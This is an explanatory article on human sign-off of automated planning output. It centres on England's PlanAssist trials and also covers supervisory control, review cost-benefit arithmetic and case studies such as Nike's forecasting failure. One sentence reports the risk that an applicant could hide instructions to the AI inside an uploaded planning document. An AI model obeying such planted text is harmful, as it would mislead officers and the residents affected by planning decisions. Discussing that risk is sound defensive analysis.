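# Human sign-off in automated planning systems and what a trained planner contributes

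## What automated planning systems do and what sign-off means

An automated planning system is software that produces a plan, or assesses a submitted one, from stated goals, rules and data. Such systems plan delivery routes, staff rotas, stock orders and radiotherapy treatments, and in England they now help councils decide whether a household may extend its home. Trained planners, people qualified by education or long practice to make and judge such plans, used to do all this work. In many fields a trained planner must still approve the software's output before anyone acts on it. This approval is usually called sign-off. Planners, ministers and software developers disagree about whether every plan needs it, and in 2026 the disagreement is most active in land-use planning, the branch of government that controls what people may build and where.

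### Making a plan and assessing one

Some systems start from a goal and search for a plan that meets it. In delivery routing, the textbook case, the software looks for the shortest round trip that visits a given set of stops. With only 20 stops there are about 60 million billion different round trips, too many for a person to compare one by one, and even a computer has to take shortcuts. The trained planner for deliveries is a transport planner or dispatcher. In a supermarket chain, it is the stock planner, who decides how much of each product to order. In a radiotherapy department, it is a dosimetrist or medical physicist, who arranges the beams so that the tumour receives its full dose and the organs around it receive as little as possible. A doctor then approves the treatment.

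People still have work to do when a computer takes over the search for a plan. OptaPlanner's *How good are human planners?*, a post from the developers of a routing and scheduling program, assigns the search to the computer and leaves a person to define its goal, enter the data and check the results. Defining the goal is slow because it means talking to each department of a business and adjusting the constraints until they fit, and repeating this when the market or the labour rules change.

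Other systems assess a plan that someone else has drawn. A homeowner or an architect submits drawings, and the software checks them against the rules and reports what it finds. The trained planner here is the planning officer, a council employee who assesses applications for permission to build. According to Designing Buildings' *Planning officer*, officers generally hold a degree-level qualification and a further one in town planning. They visit sites, negotiate conditions, write reports for committees of councillors and decide some applications themselves under delegated authority. Mondaq's *Fewer Committee Hold-ups* describes new rules, in force from 31 October 2026, that extend this authority so that officers take most planning decisions in England by default.

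Householder applications (requests for permission to extend or alter a single home) make up nearly 70 per cent of planning applications each year, according to Inside Housing's *Government unveils two new AI tools to help modernise England's planning system*. PlanAssist, which English councils are now testing on these applications, checks for missing documents, compares the proposal with constraints and policies, and drafts a report that a planning officer can edit, according to OKDIARIO's *Un 58 % menos de tiempo*.

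The consequences of a mistake depend on the kind of work. A dispatcher who gets a poor route loses some fuel and can redraw it the next day, but a wrongly granted building permission can leave a wall standing for decades beside a neighbour who had no part in drawing or approving the plan.

### The stages of a plan, and where a person can stand

A plan of either kind passes through specification, computation, checking, approval, execution and audit. One example is the scheduling of aircraft to airport gates, which Kirkpatrick, Dilkina and Havens describe in a paper in the *Workshop on Mixed-Initiative Planning and Scheduling* (Ferguson, Hayes and Sullivan, 2005), a collection about systems in which a person and a computer take turns working on the same problem. The airport first needs a master schedule, which assumes that every flight lands on time. On the day itself, as news of delays comes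 in, it needs revisions that disturb the master schedule as little as possible.

The specification is the set of goals, rules and data that define a good plan, such as the list of flights, which gates fit which aircraft, and how much disruption is tolerable. People write most of it. In the computation stage, the software searches for a schedule that fits the specification. A person can stay out of this stage, or can review a draft, add a constraint and ask for a new draft. Kirkpatrick and his co-authors recommend the second approach wherever the model leaves something out, which they suspect may be true of every field. Sometimes a rule is so specialised that the people who built the model forget it until they see a "solution" that breaks it. For example, nobody may think to mention that a gate's passenger bridge is broken until the software assigns a full aircraft to that gate.

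Checking compares the finished plan with the rules. Software can do much of this too. For example, a second program can easily confirm that no two aircraft occupy one gate at the same time. At the approval stage, a person accepts, rejects or changes the plan, and such a change is called an override. If there is no approval stage, the plan goes straight into effect. When the outcome is critical, Kirkpatrick and his co-authors want close scrutiny and final human approval before anyone carries out the plan. When the operator has to answer to others for the choice, they also want software that helps explain it. These are requirements for designers, and the framework does not count the bad plans that final approval stops.

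People can still watch and step in during execution, as gate controllers do when a flight is late, or as planning officers do when they visit a building site to check whether the work matches the permission. The last stage is audit, when someone reviews a sample of past plans to judge whether they were good and can use the findings to revise the specification.

### Sign-off, supervision by exception and audit

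Sign-off is approval by a named person, without which a plan or decision does not take effect. In the English trials, for example, a qualified planning officer must review and approve every assessment before the council decides, Inside Housing reports. The definition sets no standard of effort, so an officer who approves a draft after skimming it for thirty seconds has signed off, as has one who visits the house first.

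Under supervision by exception, plans take effect unless something flags them, and people examine only the flagged ones. Some American local governments already issue permits for home solar panels in roughly this way. English law has a similar arrangement that doesn't involve AI. A homeowner who wants one of the larger rear extensions notifies the council, which notifies the adjoining neighbours, who may object. If 42 days pass without a decision from the council, building may start. A neighbour's objection serves as the flag. The likeness is imperfect because the council can also answer sooner, but allowing building to start when the council doesn't respond has been part of ordinary planning practice for years.

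An audit examines a sample of plans, usually too late to stop them from taking effect. It is most useful for finding errors that recur across plans. If a system misplaces the edge of one conservation area, an officer who sees the affected applications weeks apart may find each of them reasonable. An auditor who compares twenty of them is more likely to notice the error.

The three arrangements differ greatly in how much people read. If a hypothetical council has 1,000 applications and its software flags 100, sign-off means opening all 1,000. Supervision by exception means opening the 100, and an audit might add 50 drawn at random from the other 900. If nine of those 900 are wrong, there is about a 60 per cent chance that the audit sample contains none of them. Finding rare errors requires large samples, or sampling aimed at the cases where errors are most likely. Sign-off puts all nine in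 front of a person, who may still miss them.

### A rear extension to a house in England

In England a householder may build many extensions without applying for planning permission, under rights known as permitted development. The limits for a single-storey rear extension, from MHCLG's *Permitted development rights for householders*, the official guidance of the Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government, depend on how far it reaches beyond the rear wall of the original house:

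| What the owner must do | Detached house | Any other house |
|---|---|---|
| Build without applying | up to 4 m | up to 3 m |
| Notify the council, which consults the neighbours | over 4 m, up to 8 m | over 3 m, up to 6 m |
| Apply for planning permission | over 8 m | over 6 m |

The extension may not be more than 4 metres high on either of the first two routes. The second route is not available in conservation areas, national parks and other protected places, so any extension there deeper than 4 or 3 metres needs a full application.

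The guidance dates from September 2019, but its figures still stand, and the 2026 version of Planning Portal's *Do you need planning permission for an extension?* gives the same ones. The permitted development change that took effect on 27 August 2026 was about domestic solar panels, as Planning Portal's *Changes to permitted development rules for domestic solar installations* (2026) explains. HomeOwners Alliance's *Permitted development explained* still describes the government's 2024 proposals for bigger extensions as possible changes.

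Suppose the owners of a detached house built in 1965, outside any protected area, want to add a single-storey kitchen 3 metres deep and 3.5 metres high. A computer can measure the depth and height. It can also calculate whether extensions and outbuildings would cover more than half the land around the original house, and whether the eaves stay under 3 metres if the new wall is within 2 metres of the boundary. It can check the address against a map of conservation areas and list any drawings missing from the owners' application, if they had to submit one. All of this is arithmetic or looking things up, provided the records are in a form that software can read, which they often are not. The government's other planning tool, Extract, turns old paper maps and files, some with handwritten notes, into usable data. Inside Housing reports an estimate that officers spend 250,000 hours a year checking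 such documents by hand.

If the kitchen meets every limit, no official approves it. The owners can ask the council for a certificate that the work is lawful, but they don't have to. Parliament and ministers made the planning judgment in advance, when they set the 4-metre limit.

Much therefore depends on whether the software applies the right rule, which engineers split into two questions. Verification is checking that a system meets its specification. Validation is checking that the specification is what people need. (Planning offices use "validate" differently, to mean checking that an application's paperwork is complete.) Suppose the developer's specification requires the program to measure from the rear wall on the submitted drawing to the outer face of the new wall, and to pass a detached house if the distance is 4 metres or less. Testers run a thousand drawings through the program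 and find every measurement correct to the centimetre, so the system passes verification. The program measures the kitchen at 3 metres and passes it.

But an earlier owner added 3 metres to the back of this house in 1990. The law counts from the original house, meaning the house as it stood on 1 July 1948 or, if it is newer, as it was first built. A new extension joined to an old one counts together with it, so the true depth is 3 + 3 = 6 metres, and the owners must go through the neighbour consultation before they build. The system therefore fails validation, and another thousand tests of the same sort would not reveal the fault, because each compares the program with the mistaken sentence in the specification. Someone who knows the rule could spot the fault by reading that sentence, and an auditor could find it by comparing the program's answers with cases that officers had decided correctly.

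Suppose instead that the owners want to build 9 metres beyond the original wall. This is no longer permitted development, but it is not forbidden either. The owners must apply, and an officer must consider the case on its merits, including whether the new wall would darken the neighbour's kitchen or replace a view of gardens with brick. The same 9 metres might do little harm behind a house on a wide plot and a lot of harm beside a narrow terrace with its only living-room window at the back. A computer can help by modelling the shadow hour by hour, and many councils use a rule of thumb for light that involves drawing a line at 45 degrees from the neighbour's window. But no measurement settles how much lost light is too much, given what the owners stand to gain.

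Extensions within the 8-metre limit can also require judgement. Even permitted development must use materials of "similar appearance" to those of the existing house. The depth and height rules depend on which side of the house is the front, and for a house on a corner plot with two plausible fronts, MHCLG advises only that "a view will need to be taken". A program can return an answer in such cases, but someone must first decide how similar the materials have to be.

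In *Using AI to support planning decisions* (2026), MHCLG divides the work in much the same way. Software sorts incoming applications, finds the relevant policies and precedents and flags constraints, while the officer balances competing considerations, brings knowledge of the area and weighs the effect on people's homes. The ministry promises that a human officer will always take part in the decision. It also names a long-term goal of near-instant processing for routine cases, and it is hard to see how an officer could give each of those more than a glance. By contrast, The Journal's *AI could be the tool*, an essay on the Irish planning system, argues that planners' judgements are inconsistent and that some systems might do better with computers monitoring the humans.

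Supporters of sign-off on every case argue that any plan that binds others, however routine it seems, needs a named person who has looked at it and will answer for it. Opponents argue that on routine cases the signature adds little except delay, and that trained planners would do more good writing the specification, handling the flagged cases and auditing the rest.

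## The case for human approval of every plan

Most people who want a trained planner to approve every plan also support the software. England's housing ministry is paying for PlanAssist, which drafts assessments of householder applications, and the ministry requires a planning officer to approve each one. Marc Warner runs Faculty, a British AI company that is helping to build the tool. In the government's press release *AI tool to slash planning decision times* (2026), he also promised that humans would keep the final sign-off.

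Chris Williamson, president of the Royal Institute of British Architects, welcomed the experiment but wanted architects and planners to keep "critical human oversight" for the sake of good design, even though architects have more reason than most to want quick decisions. He told MHCLG that planning backlogs had significantly delayed projects at 80 per cent of practices, and that over 10 per cent had abandoned projects. The Royal Town Planning Institute's code of conduct requires its members, who are professional planners, to exercise independent professional judgement, which is hard to do on a report they haven't examined. Highland Council, in the north of Scotland, also wants a person to approve what the software produces.

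### Why look at every case

The people who write a specification can include only what they have thought of. Supporters of sign-off argue that some gaps show up only when somebody compares a finished plan with the actual site. In the earlier example of the kitchen extension, the program measured from the wrong wall because its specification left out the rule about the original house. An officer standing in the garden might notice that the bricks at the back are 25 years newer than the rest. She could then tell that somebody has extended the house before, even without knowing what is wrong with the software. More testing might not have helped, since a developer who had thought to test for old extensions would probably have put them in the specification too.

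Omissions are especially hard to spot from a desk. Urbanist Architecture, a firm that prepares applications for clients, points out in *Will AI really speed up planning applications?* (2026) that anyone can check a misquoted policy once they notice it, but a report that never mentions a constraint can look complete. The firm wants officers to compare each draft with the source records, the current drawings and the site's known constraints. It also notes that an extension that is acceptable on one plot may be unacceptable next door, so a hundred good reports on other houses are weak evidence about the house being assessed.

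Live applications also differ from the ones developers test with. Urbanist Architecture gives the example of an applicant who removes an upstairs window in a revised drawing. If the software keeps using the old drawing, its report will describe overlooking from a window that is no longer in the design. Urbanist Architecture also raises the possibility that someone will hide instructions to the software in an uploaded document.

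Neighbours' comments are changing as well. Maltby and Leow (2026), writing for Faculty in *How we're building AI to help fix the English planning system*, report that AI tools now generate complaints about applications and that more complaints are arriving than ever. Haycock (2026), writing from the law firm Burges Salmon in *AI In Planning Casework*, describes extremely long submissions containing factual errors, and many near-identical letters. He explains that one good point can affect a planning decision, while a hundred poor arguments carry little weight. A summary that gave most space to the most frequent complaint could therefore obscure a less common one that matters more, and testing the summariser on letters from a few years ago might not reveal this problem.

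The Planning Inspectorate, the national agency that hears planning appeals, responded to the same problem with guidance in September 2026. Councils and applicants may use AI to summarise comments, but they must still supply the original documents. The guidance covers evidence sent to the Inspectorate and doesn't govern how councils run their own software.

Councils reached a similar conclusion about PlanAI, a separate tool that helps them analyse the public's responses to draft local plans. These plans set out where an area will allow building. One participant quoted in MHCLG Digital's *Using AI to support faster local plan consultation analysis* (2026) called the tool "not a replacement for officer expertise". The councils found it most useful with well-structured data and professional oversight. These users' opinions have some value as evidence, but they don't show how many mistakes the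 users caught.

Supporters also want someone to be able to refuse a plan. Sam Austin, a city councillor in Halifax, Nova Scotia, told Global News' *N.S. municipal politicians weigh in* that he wouldn't want AI to approve and issue a permit without a human somewhere confirming that it was correct. Under sign-off, an officer who doubts a plan can hold the file and ask for another drawing. If plans take effect by default, she has to notice the doubtful one and stop it in time. She may also have a reason to refuse that the specification doesn't cover, such as a photograph that doesn't match the house she visited.

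Urbanist Architecture argues that human review has little value unless the reviewer can question or change the software's output, and that officers need the time, competence and authority to do so. An officer who must clear forty drafts in a few days has the authority to change them but may not have the time.

One argument for human approval is that it helps the public trust planning decisions. A neighbour who loses light to a new wall may accept the loss more readily if a named officer weighed her objection and can explain why it failed. MHCLG acknowledges that planners and the public have concerns about AI in public services, and says that building their confidence is central to its approach. David Mitchell, president of the Nova Scotia Federation of Municipalities, likewise assures residents that there will "always be a human on the other end". These are officials' and politicians' judgements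 about what people will accept, and neither cites a survey or an experiment that compares trust in decisions with and without an officer. Residents who trust a decision because an officer approved it would also have reason to feel misled if they found out that she had barely read the draft.

### How PlanAssist works

PlanAssist is the largest current attempt in England to put this position into practice. Dezeen's *UK government hires Google to develop AI planning tool* reported that the government's contract was for a tool to make "near-instant decisions" on straightforward applications. Bidders had to build a working prototype, which planners and other experts judged, and Google and Faculty won. Dezeen put the contract at £6.9 million, while the June press release put it at £8.2 million. Value-added tax at 20 per cent would roughly explain the difference.

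Planners from two London boroughs, Barnet and Camden, and from mostly rural Dorset began testing the prototype of PlanAssist, then called Augmented Planning Decisions, in May 2026. MHCLG chose the three councils because their surroundings and computer systems differ. In June it planned to add nine more if the prototype proved useful, but on 30 October the government announced twelve, according to OKDIARIO, bringing the total to 15. The new councils, which include Bristol, Newcastle, Westminster and Cumberland, will join in three groups during a 12-month trial on live applications. If the trial goes well, the government wants to offer PlanAssist to every council in England by the end of 2027, though councils will be free to decline it.

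The software runs on Gemini, Google's AI model, and works from application forms, drawings, site maps and photographs. Put together, the accounts by OKDIARIO and by Maltby and Leow give this sequence:

1. The software checks that the applicant has supplied all the required documents and drawings.
2. It compares the site with recorded constraints, such as heritage protections and orders that protect particular trees.
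3. It compares the proposal with local and national planning policies.
4. It summarises the comments from neighbours and from the bodies the council has consulted.
5. It produces a step-by-step analysis and a draft report with its sources cited, and recommends that the council accept the application, accept it with conditions or decline it.
6. The officer opens the sources behind each step, edits the report, and adopts or overrules the recommendation.

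The fifth step goes further than MHCLG's division of the work, which leaves the weighing of considerations to the officer. A recommendation to decline an application provisionally answers the question the officer has to decide. Naisha Polaine, an executive director at Barnet Council, described the tool in the June press release as making "a provisional assessment". The officer can still reach a different view, but she now has the software's recommendation in front of her when she decides. That exposes her to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

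MHCLG first wants to cut the processing time for a householder application from eight weeks to four. Google DeepMind (2026) set itself the same goal in June. MHCLG's longer-term goal is near-instant processing, but it hasn't said how long an officer's review would then take. Software could not make the whole process instant for the applicant under present practice, because councils normally give neighbours about three weeks to comment.

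An instant draft followed by a proper human review is plausible for householder planning applications. Maltby and Leow count 326,200 planning applications a year across 317 councils, and put small renovations at 70 per cent of them. An average council would therefore receive about 720 small renovation applications a year, or roughly three each working day. If an officer spent half an hour on each draft, the whole council would spend an hour and a half a day on reviews. Barnet would need more than that, since it has one of the busiest planning departments in the country. The modest time needed to read every draft is one of the better arguments for sign-off in householder planning, but it doesn't apply to a supermarket that orders thousands of products every night.

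### What the 58 and 70 per cent figures measure

According to Urbanist Architecture, the government reports that PlanAssist cut the time spent on key planning tasks by 58 per cent, one of the two most publicised figures from the early tests. Larter and Thacker (2026) write "up to 58%" in the summary of Google DeepMind's own post, *Speeding up planning decisions with AI*, but OKDIARIO notes that another paragraph of the post gives 58 per cent as the average.

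"Up to 58 per cent" and "an average of 58 per cent" are different claims. If the three councils had cut their times by 58, 40 and 25 per cent, "up to 58 per cent" would be true, but the average would be 41. If 58 is the average, either all the results were close to 58 or some were higher, and "up to" is the wrong phrase.

Either way, the 58 per cent figure measures the officer's working time, not the applicant's wait. Suppose an officer does five hours of work on an application over eight weeks. A 58 per cent cut saves her 2.9 hours. The applicant benefits only if the council uses those hours to shorten its queue, and the application may still be held up by a consultee's reply or a corrected drawing. Urbanist Architecture adds that an honest total must include the time officers spend checking and correcting the software's work. Timing the draft but not the review would overstate the saving.

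Nobody outside the project can tell whether that happened. OKDIARIO examined the government's release of 30 October and Google DeepMind's post and found that neither disclosed how many applications the tests covered, how the saving was measured, or how many errors the system made. The figures come from the organisations promoting the tool, and no independent evaluation has appeared. Some saving is plausible, since checking forms and looking up policies is slow work, but a council could not yet base its staffing on the 58 per cent figure.

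The other figure is that officers approved more than 70 per cent of PlanAssist's reports without changing them. This records only what officers accepted, and OKDIARIO rightly warns against reading it as a score for accuracy. The table shows how little the figure reveals about accuracy, using two hypothetical councils that each have 100 draft reports, 10 of which contain a serious error.

| | Council with careful officers | Council with hurried officers |
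|---|---|---|
| Faulty drafts that officers correct | 8 | 0 |
| Sound drafts that officers reword | 20 | 28 |
| Reports approved unchanged | 72 | 72 |
| Faulty reports approved | 2 | 10 |

Both councils could say that officers approved 72 per cent of reports unchanged, yet the second has let through five times as many faulty ones. The figure can also make the software look worse than it is. If officers changed 28 reports only to suit the house style, all the original drafts might have been right.

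Supporters of sign-off could cite the same statistic in their favour. If officers left a little over 70 per cent of reports alone, they changed something in nearly 30 per cent, and without them those reports would have gone out as drafted. How much this supports sign-off depends on what the officers changed. The published accounts don't separate changes that may reverse a decision, such as correcting the edge of a conservation area, from those that won't, such as breaking up a long sentence.

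A better test would have a second officer assess some of the same applications without seeing the software's draft. The researchers could then compare the two results and ask a panel to settle the differences. Waiting for complaints would work less well, because in England only applicants can appeal to the Planning Inspectorate against a planning decision. Neighbours have no such appeal against a wrong approval, so those errors could stay out of the statistics for years.

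### Pre-checks in North America

Denver and Honolulu use AI at an earlier stage, to check building plans before the city's reviewers see them. Applicants can then fix missing documents and obvious problems first. Staff still decide whether to issue the permit, even when the software finds no problems. This is a cautious way to use a system whose error rate is uncertain, because a reviewer may still catch a fault the software missed, and a false alarm loses the applicant some time.

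Canada's federal government has committed $100 million over three years to help municipalities adopt AI for housing permits. According to Global News, it cites Edmonton as an example, where the city already uses automated reviews and now issues some approvals within a day. Andy Fillmore, the mayor of Halifax, supports such tools as administrative help for professional staff, not as a replacement for their judgement. Edmonton's approvals show how quickly a permit office can work when software does some of the reviewing, but without a count of faulty permits before and after automation, speed alone doesn't show whether the reviews are good enough.

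### Nike's shoe orders

Supporters of human approval can also point to companies that relied on planning software and regretted it. In 2000 Nike began using software from i2 Technologies to forecast demand for its shoes and plan what its factories should make. According to a 2004 article by Christopher Koch in *CIO* magazine, the system called for thousands more Air Garnett basketball shoes than there was demand for, and thousands too few Air Jordans. Early in 2001 Nike told investors that the trouble would cost it about $100 million in sales, and its share price fell by about a fifth.

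The causes were ordinary software problems. The program that forecast demand and the program that planned supply used different business rules and stored their data in different formats, so programmers had to move data between them by hand. Nike had also customised the software heavily, and it ran slowly and often crashed. It deleted order data six to eight weeks after entry, so planners could not look up what they had asked each factory to make.

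Human approval of the orders might have exposed the problem, if the approver had seen the totals. Anyone who knew the basketball market would probably have questioned a plan that favored Air Garnetts at the expense of Air Jordans. This supports the argument about specifications made by those who favor approval, since the mismatch between the two programs was hard to see in their rules and formats but its effect was obvious in the plan for a particular shoe.

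Approving orders one at a time would have helped much less. An order for a few hundred pairs in one size for one region looks normal whether or not it matches what Nike needs, and an approver never sees an order that the system fails to create. Nike's planners also lacked the older records they needed to judge a new order, and the company handled far too many product codes for anyone to study each one. Nike needed experienced planners to compare the combined plan with recent sales before the factories began work, and it needed a longer trial of the new system alongside the old one. The episode is good evidence that people should examine real output, but weaker evidence that they should sign every item.

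### One approval tests one plan

The main objection to universal sign-off is that an officer who approves a plan tests only that plan, not the system that made it. Urbanist Architecture mentions the risk that a council's software will repeat one misreading of a policy across its whole caseload. If such a fault affected one householder application in 200, an average council would meet it three or four times a year, and each of six officers sharing the work would see it less than once a year. An officer who noticed the fault would probably correct the draft and move on. The same fault would affect more than 1,100 applications a year across England, on Maltby and Leow's figures, yet every officer could do her job well without knowing that the problem was widespread.

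Opponents conclude that the council should focus on studying the system as a whole and check samples of finished plans instead of requiring approval for each one.

The supporters' best reply is that sign-off is the last chance to fix a faulty plan just by redrawing it. Software that is right 199 times out of 200 doesn't help a neighbour if hers is the other case and the wall is already up. An auditor who finds the error a year later can prevent the next one, but the council can't easily undo this one and may have to pay compensation if it revokes the permission.

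Supporters of human approval can also argue that it tests more than the plan under review. Each time an officer changes a draft, she has found a possible fault in the software, its data or its specification. If 15 councils recorded those changes together, with a reason for each, a fault that one officer meets once a year would appear about fifty times, and somebody would notice the pattern. PlanAssist already supports part of this, since officers can trace each step of an analysis to the information behind it. But the councils would have to record why officers changed a draft, as well as whether they did, and send the reasons to the people who maintain the software. The argument also assumes that officers notice faults, because the shared record would count any faulty draft they approved unchanged as a success.

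## The case for letting computers plan while people supervise

People who oppose universal sign-off still want trained planners to check plans, but they want the planners to choose which ones. Suppose a reviewer has 100 hours for 1,000 plans. If she divides the time evenly, each plan gets six minutes, which is enough to read a summary but probably not to study the drawings. If the software can pick out the 200 plans most likely to be wrong, she can spend half an hour on each.

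Stock ordering leaves even less time. A planner who spent ten seconds on each of 5,000 order lines would need almost 14 hours, and the orders have to go out that night. If her employer made her approve every line, she could check very little. Planning offices are under less pressure, since spending half an hour on every householder draft would take an average council only about an hour and a half a day. Opponents of universal sign-off in those offices rely more on two other arguments: that computers do routine computation better than people, and that people judge similar cases differently.

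### Supervisory control

Engineers have studied this way of working since at least the 1970s. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, examined how people could operate undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms with different amounts of computer help. When the computer does the moment-to-moment work, engineers call the operator's job supervisory control. The National Research Council's *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* defines it as starting, monitoring and adjusting processes that otherwise run automatically.

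In *Automation*, Sheridan divides the supervisor's job into six functions: planning what the automation will do, programming it, monitoring it, diagnosing problems, intervening if necessary, and learning from experience. A supermarket's stock planner might decide how much waste the shop can accept, enter the shelf life of strawberries, and watch the orders. If the software orders too few strawberries for a bank holiday, she finds out why, orders more herself, and corrects the holiday calendar for next year. Approving every order isn't one of the six functions, although a planner could choose to monitor the system that way.

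Sheridan doesn't expect automation to replace people, and he thinks people and machines do better together than either does alone. But he lists ways automation can harm the people who work with it, including loss of skill, misplaced trust and abandonment of responsibility. He admits it is hard to work out the right human role in each setting.

Sheridan and Verplank's study also introduced a scale with ten levels of automation. At level 1 a person does everything, and at level 10 the computer acts without consulting anyone. Level 5 is sign-off, where the computer carries out its plan only if a person approves. At level 6 a person has a limited time to veto the plan before it goes ahead. The 42-day rule for larger rear extensions works similarly. At level 7 the computer acts first and then reports what it did, so a person can only audit the result or try to reverse it.

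*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) separates four kinds of work: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and doing it. A designer can set a different level of automation for each, so more automation doesn't always mean less human control, as a single scale can suggest. PlanAssist does most of the gathering and analysis and recommends a decision, but the recommendation takes effect only if an officer adopts it. A council could automate more of the process for a kitchen extension that meets every measurable limit, and still leave the choice to an officer when a new wall would darken a neighbour's window.

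Parasuraman and his co-authors want designers using their model to look first at how automation affects the people who work with it, because it changes their work as well as replacing some of it. Designers should then consider how reliable the system is and how serious its mistakes would be, rather than automating as much as possible. A council that followed this advice would need to know whether its officers could still judge a difficult case after years of letting the easy ones through.

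### Thirty-one people and one delivery route

The OptaPlanner post describes a small contest that illustrates the claim that computers are better at routine computation. During two training courses, its author gave software engineers a map of dots and asked them to find the shortest round trip through all of them. They drew their routes by hand, then entered them into a program that measured the distance. He recorded each person's first attempt and their best attempt in almost 30 minutes.

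The shortest possible route was 674 units long, and none of the 31 people found it. Their best attempts ranged from 676 to 825 and averaged 732, about 9 per cent longer than necessary. Fourteen of them never improved on their first attempt. The winner's route was 0.3 per cent longer than the shortest, though the author recalls that the winner took more than the half hour. The runner-up's route was 2 per cent longer.

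The results also varied a lot from person to person. Everyone had the same map and goal, yet the worst route was 22 per cent longer than the best. A delivery company that left this task to whoever was on duty could expect its fuel bill to depend partly on who planned the routes.

The contestants were engineers, and an experienced dispatcher might have done better. The author develops planning software, so he has an interest in showing that people do badly without it. He also gives no running time for OptaPlanner on the same map. Still, there is little reason to doubt the main result, since computers are known to be good at this kind of puzzle.

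The contest's implications for sign-off are less clear, because the engineers had to find a good route, while an approver has to notice a bad one. A dispatcher who could never have found the 674-unit route might still see that it sends a heavy lorry over a weak bridge. But if the map included everything that mattered, none of her changes could have shortened the route, and most would have lengthened it.

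Even the author wants people to stay in control, with a planner to define the problem. Timefold, the company that now develops OptaPlanner's successor, gives the example of a loaded gas ship that sails 20 per cent slower than an empty one. If nobody includes this difference in the software's instructions, it can produce a schedule that looks excellent but that loaded ships are too slow to keep.

### Garry Miley's proposal for Ireland

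In land-use planning, the more important argument is that people judge similar cases differently. Garry Miley, an architect and lecturer who has also worked with Limerick City Council, makes it in an essay for The Journal. Irish councils write development plans, but planning officials have a lot of discretion over individual applications. Miley thinks that this works only if their judgement is nearly perfect and that few people are that talented.

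He proposes that councils first replace the vague language in their plans with precise rules, which he expects to be the hard part. They would then install an AI model on servers in Ireland, give it the relevant laws, plans and guidelines, and train it on past decisions. The model would check whether an application was complete and followed the rules, and people would deal with the remaining design questions.

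Miley's example is the redevelopment of the St Stephen's Green Shopping Centre in Dublin. The standard in the city's development plan, that "building heights respond to their surroundings", is open to much dispute. Miley suggests a limit of seven storeys for buildings on the Green. Software could then check the height and density, and whether the building was on the list of protected structures. The proposed entrance, which he says people on all sides consider wrong for the Green, would still need human judgement. An appeal to An Coimisiún Pleanála, the national planning appeals body, could deal with the entrance alone.

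Miley doesn't want AI to make the final decision on such an application, so he stops short of supervision by exception. He would mainly change when people use their judgement. Dubliners would argue about height once, while the council was writing the rule, and the rule would then apply to every developer. England's permitted development limits already work this way.

The drawback is that a fixed limit can't take account of the particular building. An eighth storey set well back from the street might bother nobody, while a flat seven-storey block could spoil the view from the park. Miley accepts that cities planned by strict rules can look dull, and this is part of the reason for giving officials discretion.

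Two parts of the proposal also fit badly with his division between clear rules and human judgement. He wants the software to read the public's submissions and separate relevant planning arguments from attempts to stir up controversy, which requires more judgement than counting storeys. He would train it on past decisions, but the planners whose judgement he doubts made those decisions, and the model might learn their inconsistencies.

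Miley gives no data on how often Irish planners disagree, and says he has no statistics to support his expectation that the savings would cover the costs. A council could measure how often its officers disagree by giving several of them the same 50 applications and comparing their decisions. If they nearly always agreed about kitchen extensions, automation would do little to improve consistency there, though it might still save time.

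### When a review is worth its cost

Whether to review a plan depends partly on how often the plans are wrong. Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, offered a way to decide whether a person or a machine should watch for failures. They compared the expected value of each choice, using the chance of a failure, how often the person or machine would miss one or raise a false alarm, and what those mistakes would cost. The same reasoning works for sign-off, with six quantities:

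- p is the share of plans that are faulty.
- d is the share of faulty plans that the reviewer catches and corrects.
- L is the loss avoided each time she does so.
- c is the cost of one review.
- f is the share of good plans that she spoils by changing them.
- K is the loss from spoiling one.

Take one plan at random. The chance that it is faulty and that she catches the fault is p × d, so the expected benefit of reviewing it is p × d × L. The review costs c whatever she finds. The chance that the plan is good and she spoils it is (1 − p) × f, which adds an expected loss of (1 − p) × f × K. Reviewing is therefore worthwhile when

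**p × d × L > c + (1 − p) × f × K**

Here is an example with invented numbers. A council has 1,000 plans to review, at £40 each. Its reviewers catch 60 per cent of faulty plans, and each catch avoids a loss of £5,000. They also spoil 1 per cent of good plans, at a cost of £500 each. The table compares three situations. In the last one, the software flags 200 plans, including eight of the ten faulty ones.

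| | Review all 1,000; 2% are faulty | Review all 1,000; 1% are faulty | Review only the 200 flagged; 1% of all plans are faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty plans caught, on average | 12 of 20 | 6 of 10 | 4.8 of 10 |
| Loss avoided | £60,000 | £30,000 | £24,000 |
| Cost of reviews | £40,000 | £40,000 | £8,000 |
| Loss from spoiled plans | £4,900 | £4,950 | £960 |
| Net result | gain of £15,100 | loss of £14,950 | gain of £15,040 |

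The same reviewers are worth paying for at a fault rate of 2 per cent but not at 1 per cent, and the break-even point is about 1.5 per cent. This is the best reply opponents of universal sign-off have to people who cite the faults that reviewers catch. In the middle column, the reviewers catch six faulty plans, but the council would still have been better off without the reviews.

Factories have used a simpler version of this rule for decades. The statistician W. Edwards Deming said a factory should inspect every part if the share of defective parts is above a threshold, and none if it is below. Baudin (2017) gives the threshold as the cost of inspecting one part divided by the cost of accepting a defective one. With the council's numbers, it would be £40 ÷ £5,000, or 0.8 per cent. The council's break-even point is nearly twice as high because its reviewers miss some faults and spoil some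 good plans, which Deming's rule doesn't allow for.

Flagging works because it divides the plans into two groups with very different fault rates. Of the 200 flagged plans, 4 per cent are faulty, well above the break-even point, compared with 0.25 per cent of the other 800. Reviewing those 800 as well would lose £29,990. The benefit depends on how accurate the flags are. If the software chose its 200 plans at random, they would contain two faulty ones on average, and reviewing them would lose £2,990.

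The answer also depends heavily on L, the loss avoided by each caught fault. If L were £7,500 instead of £5,000, reviewing every plan would roughly cover its costs even at a fault rate of 1 per cent. In land-use planning, much of the loss falls on neighbours, so a council that counted only its own costs would set L too low and review too little. Reviewing only the flagged plans saves the council money but leaves an average of 5.2 faulty plans in place, compared with 4 if it reviews everything, and the neighbours affected by the extra faults may not think the saving justifies them.

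Reviewing every plan is worth less when reviewers catch fewer faults. If they caught only 30 per cent, it would lose £14,900 even with 2 per cent of plans faulty. Supporters of sign-off therefore need evidence about how many faults reviewers catch in practice, and opponents need evidence that the software flags the right plans.

Deming hoped that factories would improve their processes until they could stop inspecting every part. Papadakis examined several manufacturing cases and found that inspecting every part saved money where Deming's rule called for it, but in several of those cases the process never became good enough for the factory to stop. The same may be true of some planning work, so a council that introduces universal sign-off as a temporary stage might have to keep it for a long time.

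### Estimating the fault rate by audit

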